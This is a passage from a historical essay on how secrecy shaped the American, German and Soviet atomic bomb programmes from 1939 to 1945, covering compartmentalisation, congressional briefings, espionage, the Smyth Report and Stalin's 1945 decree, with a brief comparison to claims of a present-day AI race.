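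Others complained too. Edward Condon, a physicist, left Los Alamos after a month and said that the policy was like working with "three hands tied behind your back". Compton asked as early as December 1942 for more people to be exempt from the restrictions. British visitors thought the Americans had already compartmentalised the work too much to run it efficiently, and found that their hosts also used the rule as an excuse to tell them nothing. James Franck, a German-born physicist at Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had needed to be strict, but thought the project had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and time.

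Groves saw no trade-off between secrecy and efficiency. He argued that compartmentalisation made the project more efficient because it made people "stick to their knitting". He said the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy anyone's curiosity. The historian Stanley Goldberg points out in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project. Most of his employees were building or running plants, and an explanation of neutron physics would not have helped them do that work.

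Groves's argument is much weaker for research. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT and Los Alamos both let their scientists discuss their work with each other, and both produced what the government wanted. Nobody ran a similar laboratory under Groves's preferred rules, so we can't measure the difference, but he made the largest exception for the hardest scientific problem, which suggests that the rules were less suited to research.

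### Keeping Congress in the dark

Groves's rule also applied to members of Congress. This was easy at first, because the project drew on money that Congress had already voted for the Army's engineers. But by early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next financial year, which was too much to hide in the general budget without help.

Roosevelt told Stimson, Marshall and Bush to brief the leaders of both parties. On 18 February they met three members of the House of Representatives, including Speaker Sam Rayburn. Stimson covered the history and cost, Bush the science and Marshall the military use. The representatives promised to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. Four senators received a similar briefing in June and made similar promises. Almost everyone else in Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

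A few members of Congress put the secret at risk. Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri, led a committee investigating waste in war spending, which had noticed the large sites. In late 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that the committee was about to look into a half-billion-dollar project in Washington State, and the censors had to get the story withdrawn. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, wrote to Stimson that he had heard the project involved "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the product would keep Berlin burning for a year. He threatened to oppose the funding and air the rumours publicly unless Stimson told him the secret.

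Wellerstein writes that Stimson kept Engel out and that Engel eventually complied. The National Counterintelligence Center's account is slightly more favourable to Engel. Stimson and one of Engel's fellow congressmen persuaded him not to object on the floor of the House, but only by promising him a visit to some of the project's sites. In May he and four colleagues spent two days at Oak Ridge and came back satisfied.

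Truman became president on 12 April 1945, when Roosevelt died. Twelve days later, in *Letter from Secretary of War Henry Stimson to President Harry S. Truman*, Stimson (1945) asked him for a meeting about a highly secret matter. Truman now had to decide whether to use the bomb, but he had been outside the group that discussed it, both as a senator and as vice president.

Wellerstein observes that Germany probably could not have stopped the American project by learning about it, but Congress could have done so by cutting off the money or forcing a public debate. *The Manhattan Project* calls secrecy a "blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. That freedom helped Groves, but it has nothing to do with keeping information from an enemy, and a government could get it just as easily for a project that deserved to fail.

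### The scientists and policy

Secrecy also limited who could discuss what the bomb was for. Bush reported to Roosevelt in March 1942 that policy questions were still confined to the Top Policy Group, while a different group handled the technical work. The Top Policy Group had no physicists. Bush was an engineer and Conant a chemist, and both were by then mainly administrators.

By 1944 the scientists at Chicago had solved most of their main problems and had time to think about the future. In July some of them issued *Prospectus on Nucleonics*, which called for an international organisation to prevent nuclear war. According to the CERN Courier, Szilard, Franck and others tried to tell policymakers that the ideas behind the bomb could not stay secret, and that many countries could make one if they obtained the material.

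Szilard went back to Albert Einstein in March 1945 for another letter to Roosevelt. Einstein (1945), in *Einstein's Second Letter to President Roosevelt*, explained that the secrecy rules did not allow Szilard to tell him about the work, so he could say only that Szilard was worried about the lack of contact between the scientists and policymakers. Roosevelt died before he could meet Szilard.

In June a committee of Chicago scientists under Franck sent the War Department a report opposing a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. It recommended first demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island, in front of observers from many countries. The committee argued that a surprise attack would make it much harder to agree on international control afterwards, and that the United States could not rely on secrecy to keep its lead for more than a few years. In July Szilard collected about 70 signatures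 at Chicago for a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. The petition had to go through the Army's secure channels, and Truman apparently never saw it.

Edward Teller refused to sign Szilard's petition. He replied that he did not feel entitled to object to how the military used the weapon, and he thought that using it in combat might even be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. He felt entitled only to argue for lifting the secrecy, at least on the broad issues, so that the public would know the facts.

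Secrecy kept the scientists from appealing to the public and made it hard for them even to reach the president, but it does not fully explain their failure. Policymakers also had scientific advice that did not support Franck and Szilard. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton advised Stimson's committee in June 1945 and reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis of why Szilard and his allies had so little influence. The strong form of their conclusion is that only people with the power to make a decision can reliably affect it. Langosco is not fully convinced, but accepts the weaker claim that anyone who wants influence needs to understand the institutions they are dealing with. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. Oliphant had no power to decide anything in Washington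 in 1941, but he influenced the decision by going to people who could persuade Bush.

### Bohr's proposal

In a memorandum of July 1944, Bohr argued that continued secrecy would not work and that only an open exchange of information could prevent an arms race. He knew that the Soviets had been aware of the American project since 1942, and expected them to do everything they could to catch up. He therefore wanted the United States and Britain to go much further than a demonstration, by telling the world about the bomb and proposing international control.

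Bohr met both Churchill and Roosevelt but persuaded neither, and Churchill was particularly hostile. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* of 19 September (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944), the two leaders rejected the suggestion to inform the world and agreed that the matter should remain "of the utmost secrecy". They also agreed to continue their own collaboration after the war. The last of the document's three points called for inquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who was spying for the Soviet Union, had been at Los Alamos for about a month.

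Bohr was right that secrecy was failing, and this weakened the main objection to his plan. If Stalin already knew about the bomb project, Roosevelt could have told him about it without revealing much. An offer would not necessarily have prevented an arms race. Stalin might have welcomed the information and continued with his own bomb, and nobody had worked out how inspectors would check that he had stopped. Still, a limited approach to Stalin would have carried little risk, and Roosevelt and Churchill rejected it before a bomb existed and while the three countries were still allies.

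Bush and Conant had similar worries but expressed them more cautiously. According to Atomic Archive's *Postwar Planning*, they told Stimson on the same day that a free country could not keep the secret for long and should release selected information. Bush also feared that an exclusive arrangement with Britain would start an arms race with the Soviet Union.

### How well the secret held

The Federation of American Scientists, in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, gives figures from the Army's history of the project. Agents handled more than 1,500 leaks of secret information to unauthorised people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. They also acted on more than 1,200 breaches of document-handling rules. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, and the usual penalty was a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

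Some investigations led nowhere. In 1943 agents investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached that tiny amounts of uranium-235 held devastating energy, but that God's power was infinitely greater. The agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. At Oak Ridge, somebody drove nails through electric cables to the gaseous diffusion plant. Investigators suspected disgruntled workers but never found the culprit.

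These figures show how hard the security service worked, but they do not measure how many leaks it missed. We have better evidence from how much different groups knew by August 1945.

Most of the workers knew very little, and many learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. But in Washington, according to Wellerstein, it was an open secret among politicians and journalists that the Army was working on an atomic weapon. Early in 1945, seven Indian scientists on an official visit alarmed Groves's staff by asking to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. The scientists said they had simply deduced what was going on.

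The Axis powers seem to have learned almost nothing of use about the project. This was the most important result during the war, because the Americans feared that Germany would speed up its own work if it knew about theirs. The project's investigators found no Axis espionage and no sign that Germany had made a serious attempt at it, so it is hard to judge how much credit the security system deserves.

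The Soviet Union tried to spy on the programme. American agents broke up Soviet contacts at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories, though a good deal of technical information had already got out of Chicago. Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that Groves's security forces opened mail and monitored telephones at Los Alamos but caught no spies there. There were at least three, and together they gave Moscow detailed information about the implosion bomb.

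Groves could have argued that this proved him right about the colloquium. Two of the spies, Fuchs and the young physicist Theodore Hall, were scientists who benefited from the free discussion at Los Alamos. But the third, David Greenglass, was an Army machinist, part of a group excluded under the compromise over the colloquium. He passed on details of the explosive lenses he was helping to make, which he would have needed to know under any rules. Compartmentalisation limits what each spy can learn, but it can't keep a secret from a spy who needs it to do his job. Stricter rules for the scientists might have kept some information from Fuchs, but at the risk of not solving implosion in time.

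### The Smyth Report

In 1944 the project's leaders also began preparing to release some of its secrets. Groves knew that thousands of scientists would return to their universities after the war and would talk about their work. He therefore had the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth write a history of the project for publication. According to Ord, the report was meant to make clear to scientists that they could discuss what was in it but would face prosecution if they revealed key secrets that it left out.

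On 2 August 1945, four days before Hiroshima, Stimson, Groves, Conant and others met to decide whether to release the Smyth Report on the bomb programme as soon as the bomb had been used. The British resisted, and the Quebec Agreement required their consent. Truman approved the release only after both bombings, and the report came out on 12 August.

The Smyth Report described how to separate isotopes, build reactors and produce plutonium, but not implosion. It would have saved other countries much work. Ord thinks it was less useful to the Soviets, who already knew much of it from spies, although it helped them confirm that the stolen information was genuine. Readers could also infer more from the published facts. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes nine young physicists in Philadelphia who wrote a manuscript to show that scientific secrecy was futile.

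The first release included a sentence about reactor poisoning that Groves's staff had meant to leave out. Reactor poisoning happens when a by-product of fission builds up inside a reactor and absorbs neutrons, which can shut the reaction down. The staff removed the sentence from the second release, but within a few months the Soviets had compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

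## Germany, 1939 to 1942: a secret programme that was never mobilised

When war broke out in September 1939, Germany was the only country whose army had an office for nuclear research. Less than three years later, while the United States was preparing to build bomb factories, the German army handed its project to a civilian research council. The project was secret throughout, so an early start and secrecy are not enough to make a government mobilise.

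### The Uranium Club

Three German scientists wrote to their authorities in April 1939: the Göttingen physicists Georg Joos and Wilhelm Hanle, and the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck. Harteck told Army Ordnance, the office that developed the army's weapons, that fission might produce a powerful explosive. He later explained that there was no support for scientific research at the time. Officials called a secret meeting, which set up a working group that became known as the Uranium Club. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) dates the meeting to 24 April, while Ord dates it to 29 April.

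Army Ordnance opened its own nuclear section in June under the physicist Kurt Diebner. Shortly before the war, the army took over the whole project, drafting the Göttingen scientists and removing their equipment. In September it asked Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading theoretical physicist, to work out how the country might use nuclear energy. He reported in December that a reactor could run on natural uranium with a suitable moderator, and that an explosive would need almost pure uranium-235, which would take an enormous technical effort to produce.

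Heisenberg therefore had part of the answer three months before Frisch and Peierls. But he gave the explosive only half a page of a 42-page report, and *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) describes what he had in mind as an exploding reactor. Nobody in Germany produced a feasibility finding with an amount of uranium and a price that a minister could accept or reject.

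In January 1940 the army seized half of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and put Diebner in charge. The historian Mark Walker calls the institute the project's central but not exclusive site (Walker 2014, *Eine Waffenschmiede*). Universities and other institutes did the rest of the work. Fewer than 100 people worked on the project, in 22 institutes across 12 cities, and about three quarters of their work was basic science.

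Army Ordnance ordered the research groups to keep their results secret even from each other. Scientists sent in ten typed copies of each report, and the office decided who else could read them. Popp and de Klerk found that the office never brought together groups working on the same problem to compare progress. Groves's rules at least suited people who were building plants, whereas the German project was small enough to meet in one lecture hall and consisted almost entirely of researchers.

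The groups also competed for materials. In the spring of 1940 Harteck borrowed 15 tonnes of dry ice from the chemical industry to use as a moderator, and asked Diebner and Heisenberg for all the uranium they could lend him. They sent 185 kilograms, and the experiment failed. A recent calculation suggests that he needed at least 12 tonnes of uranium oxide for a chain reaction. Germany may not have had that much ready then, but it later took 370 tonnes from Belgium and gave none of it to the project. When heavy water began to arrive, officials divided it among three sets of experiments, though none of them had enough.

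The project cost about 10 million marks over the whole war. That was $2 million to $4 million, depending on the exchange rate, or 0.1% to 0.2% of the American total.

### Graphite and heavy water

Germany's reactor work depended on finding a moderator that absorbed very few neutrons. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, make a good case that the usual story about graphite is mostly wrong. In that story, Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, mismeasured graphite in January 1941 and so misdirected the project. Heisenberg blamed Bothe after the war.

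Bothe measured how far neutrons spread through a stack of graphite before they were absorbed, a distance $L$ of about 36 centimetres. The absorption cross-section then follows from

$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of atoms per unit volume and $\sigma_s$ is the cross-section for scattering. Bothe used 4 barns for scattering, but the modern figure is 4.93, so his result for absorption was about 20 per cent too high. Fermi's group used nearly the same wrong number.

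Bothe then had to separate the absorption due to carbon from that due to impurities. He burned some of the graphite and measured the ash, not knowing that boron, the worst impurity, escapes during burning. Fermi did the same experiment within two weeks of Bothe and was equally puzzled by the result, but his colleague Szilard guessed what had happened to the boron and kept pestering the manufacturers about it.

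Hanle found the boron in Bothe's graphite that April, but Bothe apparently never heard about it directly. Compartmentalisation seems to have kept the finding from him, but this probably made no difference, because the army's reviewers knew about the boron by February 1942 and concluded that nobody could practically make purer graphite. With the errors corrected, the German graphite's neutron absorption was nearly twice that of the graphite in Fermi's first reactor (7.7 thousandths of a barn against 4.1). The Americans had found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, whereas Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940 and needed its own coke for steel.

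Some doubt remains about whether Germany could have used graphite. A former Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have supplied purer graphite, though Park and colleagues suspect he was thinking of a heat treatment that does not remove boron. A 1980 analysis found that a reactor with German graphite would have had to be much larger than Fermi's. Popp and de Klerk took this to mean that Germany could have built one, while Park and colleagues concluded that it would have been impractical. By 2026 Popp and de Klerk had come to think that choosing heavy water was correct.

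The route was still slow. The only large heavy water plant was in occupied Norway, and even after Harteck improved the process it produced at most 180 kilograms a month. The first American heavy water reactor used 6,300 kilograms, almost three years of output at that rate, and ran at only 300 kilowatts. A natural uranium reactor makes about three quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, so one of that size would have needed more than 70 years to make enough for a bomb.

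### The decisions of 1942

In December 1941, with the German advance stopped outside Moscow, Army Ordnance had to concentrate on weapons that would be ready within about nine months. Its review of the uranium project, finished in February 1942, drew on some 140 secret reports. The review's introduction praised "element 94" (plutonium) as a possible explosive. German physicists had learned of this possibility in the summer of 1940, partly from the Berkeley paper on neptunium, whose publication American physicists had failed to prevent. But the technical chapters contained no work on plutonium or on the physics of a bomb. The reviewers planned to start developing an explosive only after building an experimental reactor.

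The army then gave up control of the project. The scientists wanted to keep their funding and avoid being sent to the front, so they had to persuade political leaders that the work mattered. According to Walker, Heisenberg told these leaders that uranium-235 and plutonium would make explosives of "utterly unimaginable effect", but he did not promise a bomb in time for the war. He argued that Germany should continue because the Americans were probably working on the same thing.

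In June 1942 the new armaments minister, Albert Speer, met the scientists and several generals, some of whom had become interested in a bomb. The scientists' secret reports had never asked for more money or staff, and Speer offered more than they wanted. He promised to use all his powers to build cyclotrons as large as the American ones, which the scientists needed to make even traces of plutonium. Heisenberg declined, saying that Germany lacked the experience. Speer concluded that there would be no atomic bomb during the war, and he continued to support the research at the scale of a university project. *Mythos Atombombe*, a German lecture handout, puts the funding at about a million marks a year.

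Germany could still mobilise for a new weapon in 1942, but Speer backed the V-2 rocket instead. The V-2 cost 2 billion marks, 200 times as much as the uranium project, and used about 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers, a third of whom died.

He was probably right that a bomb would come too late. By the end of the war Oak Ridge was using nearly 1 per cent of American electricity, equivalent to about 3 per cent of Germany's, and German plants on that scale would have been easy targets for Allied bombers. Plutonium would have taken fewer resources. Popp and colleagues think that a determined programme might just have produced a few plutonium bombs in 1944, but only if it had begun by about the middle of 1940. Germany had just defeated France then and saw no need for a new weapon, and when it later needed one, there was too little time left to build it.

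### Error, judgment or reluctance

Historians and physicists have argued for 80 years about why the Germans got no further. Much of the argument depends on recordings from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists, including Heisenberg, for six months from July 1945. Hidden microphones picked up their conversations. According to *Bruno Touschek in Germany after the War* (2019), the main purpose was for the Allies to learn how close Germany had come to a bomb.

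When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg tried to explain the bomb to the others and got the critical mass badly wrong, though he soon corrected himself in a lecture. Bethe (2000), in *The German Uranium Project*, took the first attempt as a sign that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb during the war. Hans Bethe had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, so he knew what a physicist who had worked on a bomb would know. Walker has called the mistake a temporary confusion. It is hard to believe that Heisenberg would have forgotten how to do the calculation if he had once done it carefully, and his quick correction suggests that he could have done it at any time. The evidence for a better wartime estimate is thin. *Why 3rd Reich produced no atomic bomb*, a transcript of a talk, derives a figure of 10 to 100 kilograms from a German patent application, but the applicant misunderstood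 how a bomb works.

Nobody did the calculation, and Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, thinks that Heisenberg deliberately avoided it and was relieved when the government's decision spared him a choice between building the bomb and risking his life by refusing. Popp and de Klerk go further and argue that there must have been a strategy, because all of the dozen oddities they list, such as the refusal of cyclotrons and the tiny loan of uranium to Harteck, slowed the project. Heisenberg did say after the war that he had opposed Harteck's experiment and had wanted to avoid a large effort towards a bomb.

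This inference is weak. A small, poorly funded project run by academics who disliked one another would produce many of the same oddities, all of which would cause delay. Heisenberg also had strong reasons after 1945 to remember himself as reluctant. He had told politicians about unimaginably powerful explosives, which he would have been unlikely to do if he wanted to keep them from taking an interest. The scientists also had a more ordinary motive for caution. Abraham Esau, who ran the project before and after Diebner, warned them that if they talked up a bomb they could spend two years behind barbed wire, and would be lost if they then had nothing to show.

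Walker argues that whether Germany tried to build an atomic bomb depends on what one means by trying. In his view, the state never made the industrial effort, but the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues agree about the state but sharply disagree about the scientists, since calculating a critical mass takes only pencil and paper. They now say that we will never know whether the physicists held back out of caution towards the regime.

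The industrial judgment seems enough to explain the 1942 decision, but it doesn't explain the missing calculation. That calculation mattered more in 1940, when a figure like Frisch and Peierls's might have persuaded somebody to pay for a real programme. Reluctance could be part of the reason it was missing, but so could Heisenberg's early conviction that the job was too big, which left him little reason to work out the details.

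### What the Allies knew

In June 1942, the month of Speer's meeting, Arthur Compton warned Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they would probably be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German project. He correctly assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own colleagues and had started earlier, but he was wrong to assume that their government had drawn the same conclusions.

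Germany's scientific publications offered some evidence that it had not mobilised its physicists to build a bomb. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed most. In Britain, Peierls read the journals for the first few years of the war and found the results reassuring. Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg edited. They drew the opposite conclusion about America, where the physicists' names had vanished from print. But a government could fake such evidence. When Oppenheimer saw a German paper in March 1944 that showed revealing ignorance, he warned that the ignorance might be feigned.

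By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no progress. It had a well-placed source, Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for a scientific publisher in Germany. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not accept the conclusion as final while there was any definite possibility that it was wrong. In February Stimson told congressmen that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

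The Alsos mission, a group of scientists and intelligence officers, followed the Allied armies across Europe to investigate the German programme. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from interviews and captured documents and laboratories that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves was not fully convinced until the following spring, when the Allies had seized the German materials and scientists.

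Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why. Some others, such as Szilard, stayed in the project and tried to influence how the government used the weapon, but most carried on as before. Many of the scientists had started work because they feared a German bomb, but there were now other reasons to finish. The war with Japan continued, and the government had already spent most of the money, so the remaining cost was comparatively small.

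### Races against nobody

People who doubt present claims of an AI race sometimes cite this history. They argue that the Allies rushed to beat a German programme that was never mobilised, and that the main effect was to bring nuclear weapons into the world years earlier, perhaps by a decade, while Stalin was still alive. They also cite the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the Americans had about forty. In both cases secrecy made the error harder to correct, because few people could see the evidence and those who doubted it had trouble being heard. People who cite these cases conclude that experts should make sure a race exists before they endorse it.

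The Allies could not safely have assumed at the time that Germany would fail to mobilise its programme. Germans had discovered fission, and Germany controlled uranium mines and the Norwegian heavy water plant. A country at war with Hitler could reasonably spend a small fraction of its income to guard against even a one-in-ten chance that he alone would have the bomb.

That reply is convincing for 1942 but less so for later years. Compton had asked for more intelligence in his June 1942 memorandum, yet Groves did not appoint a dedicated group to study the German project until late 1943, when construction of the plants was already well under way. An earlier investigation would have cost very little compared with the plants. The Americans were also learning how much industry a bomb required, which alone should have made a hidden German bomb project seem less likely. Almost nothing short of occupying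 Germany could have met Groves's standard of proof.

Better intelligence might not have stopped the programme, since the MAUD Committee had already argued that no country would want to be without such a weapon. Governments can also underestimate a rival's progress. After the war, American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build its first bomb, but it took four years.

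## The Soviet Union, 1940 to 1949: responding to another state's secret programme

Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist training as an air force engineer, noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. Fission had been the most active subject in the field two years earlier, so he correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. Szilard and Breit had arranged in 1940 for journals to withhold such papers to keep the research from physicists in Germany.

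According to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, Flerov first wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, enclosing pages of calculations and a sketch of a gun-type bomb, but Kurchatov did not reply. In April Flerov wrote to Stalin and warned that if the West got a bomb first, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work. Nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter.

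Flerov could tell from the lack of fission papers in the journals that the Americans thought the subject worth hiding, but not whether a bomb would work or what it would cost. He noticed the papers were missing only because he expected them. If physicists had stopped publishing in 1935, when Szilard first suggested doing so and hardly anyone worked on chain reactions, he would have had little to notice.

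### Warnings that Moscow did not believe

The Soviet Union had physicists who could have reached a feasibility finding on their own. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, starting from a paper Peierls had published openly, calculated in 1941 that the critical mass was 10 kilograms. The MAUD Committee's figure that summer was 11 kilograms. Germany invaded in June, before the two men could publish, and nearly all Soviet work on fission stopped.

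Officials had also heard from scientists directly. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged the defence minister to organise military work on atomic energy. The army's chemical defence office sent the director of the Radium Institute a proposal by Maslov and his Kharkov colleagues. Khlopin (1941), in *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences*, raised the problem of getting enough separated isotopes for practical work, a difficulty that had also discouraged Heisenberg.

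In September 1941, John Cairncross, the private secretary to a British minister, gave Soviet intelligence a summary of the MAUD report. Moscow now knew, at about the same time as American scientists, that a rival government had judged a bomb feasible and had estimated how much uranium it would need and when it could be ready, but the Soviet government took no action for a year.

The main reason was that the German army was approaching Moscow. But Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, also distrusted the report. Cairncross belonged to a group of five spies recruited at Cambridge, and their material was so good that Beria suspected a trap. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes a Soviet intelligence officer who recalled Beria's fear that the enemy wanted to lure the Soviet Union into spending enormous sums on something with no future. Intelligence officers did try to check.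 Notes from their files in the Wilson Center's *Yellow Notebook No.1 Translated* record a second-hand tip from New York about a new explosive, which Moscow asked London to verify through Cairncross, one of the spies Beria doubted.

Beria's suspicion was reasonable, since a state can plant false secrets to make a rival waste money. Moscow learned of the bomb despite American and British secrecy, but that secrecy made the reports harder to believe because Soviet officials had no public information to compare them with.

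### Kurchatov's laboratory

Stalin restarted the research on 28 September 1942, after further reports, some about German work. His order (Wilson Center, *Decree No. 2352 cc of Ukrainian State Committee of Defence*, 1942) provided for one laboratory, small-scale equipment for separating isotopes, and a report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The MAUD Committee had answered that question fourteen months earlier, and Moscow had at least a summary of its findings.

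In February 1943 the government put Kurchatov in charge. He was 40 and had spent the first months of the war protecting ships from magnetic mines. His initial resources included 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and ten apartments (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*). In 1944 the laboratory still employed about 100 people, including support staff. By Ord's figures, a graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of uranium, but the plan for 1944 called for half a tonne of the metal.

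Kurchatov had read the British material and told the government that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. He also doubted that the Soviet Union could build one in time to affect the war, and Pyotr Kapitsa, one of its best-known physicists, said the same to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. The United States could spare the resources to pursue a bomb as insurance, but in 1942 the Soviet Union was fighting for survival and had little reason to take steel and engineers from the army for a weapon that would arrive after the war was decided.

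This argument weakened as the Germans retreated, but the programme still grew slowly. In September 1944 Kurchatov, who had just studied 3,000 pages of new intelligence, complained to Beria that the Soviet position was "completely unsatisfactory" (Kurchatov (1944), in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*). On the same day, according to Merkulov (1944), in *Letter from Boris Merkulov (USSR People's Commissar for State Security)*, Beria asked the intelligence service for more detail on foreign work. Beria took over the project from Molotov that December. In May 1945, with the war in Europe over, he and Kurchatov asked Stalin to expand the laboratory by only about 400 people.

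### What the spies supplied

Soviet intelligence eventually collected about 10,000 pages on the bomb. The items below, mostly from Ord's list, mattered most.

| When | What Moscow learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | The MAUD Committee thought a bomb practicable | John Cairncross |
| March 1943 | Reactors could run on natural uranium | Possibly Klaus Fuchs |
| March 1943 | Those reactors would make plutonium, which would work in a bomb | Possibly Fuchs |
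| Late 1944 to October 1945 | How to build an implosion bomb | Theodore Hall, Fuchs and David Greenglass |

(Accounts differ on when Fuchs handed over his full description of the implosion bomb. The New York Review of Books gives June 1945, and Ord October.)

The news about reactors helped, although it came with little explanation. According to Ord, Soviet physicists had considered only an even mixture of uranium and moderator, which they calculated in 1940 would need enriched uranium. Once they knew that others were using natural uranium, they reconsidered and almost immediately found the solution of spacing lumps of uranium through the moderator. Neutrons then slow down in the moderator, away from the uranium-238 that would otherwise absorb many of them. Ord may exaggerate the earlier mistake, because Kovalchuk and colleagues cite a 1940 lecture in which Kurchatov listed natural uranium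 and heavy water as a possible combination for a reactor.

The Soviet physicists needed detailed information about plutonium. They had no sample to measure, so they could not have known that reactor plutonium undergoes too much spontaneous fission for a gun-type bomb, even though Flerov had helped discover spontaneous fission in uranium in 1940. Fuchs's information spared them the setback that had forced Los Alamos to turn to implosion.

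Fuchs and Hall spied mainly out of conviction. Fuchs, a communist who had fled the Nazis, began spying in Britain. Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Hall said the Soviet Union should not face blackmail at a peace conference. Ord adds that Soviet recruiters seldom offered physicists money, because appeals to the good of the world worked better.

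Such people are hard to screen out, especially when their employer is short of physicists and the country they favour is an ally. Need-to-know rules could not keep the design from the people working on it, so the risk of a leak depended heavily on how many people had that access. If one scientist in a thousand would spy out of conviction, the chance of at least one spy is about 10 per cent among 100 scientists who know the whole design, and 63 per cent ($1 - 0.999^{1000}$) among 1,000.

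Soviet officials received the implosion design from both Fuchs and Hall, so they could be more confident that it was not American disinformation. British and American investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, by decrypting Soviet cables.

### How much time the spies saved

Ord gives the usual estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Kovalchuk and colleagues put the saving at about one year, though they work at the institute that grew out of Kurchatov's laboratory and have some reason to credit the physicists over the spies. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which implies a saving of two or three years.

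The two-year estimate depends mainly on plutonium. Soviet physicists learned of that route in March 1943, but without spies they might have had to wait until August 1945. But for most of that period they had too little uranium to make much use of the knowledge. In 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found 100 tonnes of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov thought this brought the first reactor forward by a year. Some of the time saved that people credit to espionage therefore also depended on a lucky find.

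Soviet enrichment plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. With that material, engineers could have built a gun-type bomb without knowing anything about implosion, so the stolen implosion design probably saved about two years at most. Espionage as a whole could have saved more time, because spies had also helped with enrichment.

The Smyth Report would have been available to the Soviet Union even without espionage. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian Michael Gordin, who describes how the Soviet programme used the report as a textbook for thousands of engineers. Kurchatov could show the stolen documents to very few people, so the published report may have helped more people.

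### Hiroshima and the decree of 20 August 1945

Before the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Soviet agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on about 10 July and expected a yield equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. At the conference Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. Stalin showed little interest, but according to the Nuclear Museum he told his advisers that the Americans "simply want to raise the price" and that Kurchatov had to hurry. Stalin did not mobilise until 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima.

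Stalin signed the order (*Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op*, 1945, Wilson Center) as chairman of the State Defence Committee, the small group that had run the country during the war.

| Clause | What Stalin ordered |
|---|---|
| 1 | A Special Committee of nine, with Beria in the chair and two physicists, Kurchatov and Kapitsa, among its members |
| 2 | The committee to supervise everything from research and uranium mining, at home and abroad, to producing the bomb |
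| 3 | A Technical Council of eleven, mostly scientists, to examine plans and designs first |
| 4 | A First Main Directorate to manage the laboratories, design offices and factories |
| 5 and 6 | The committee to draw up a work plan for Stalin, issue binding orders to other departments and bring decisions straight to him, with its own staff and bank account |
| 7 | The committee to set the directorate's money, workforce and materials, for the state planners to include in their plans |
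| 8 | The state planning agency to open an office just for this work |
| 9 | Funding under a special budget heading, with no need to register staff with the financial authorities |
| 10 | Boris Vannikov to leave his post as munitions minister and run the directorate |
| 11 | Nobody to interfere with the directorate, or ask about its work, without the State Defence Committee's permission |
| 12 | The committee to propose within ten days which institutes and factories to take over |
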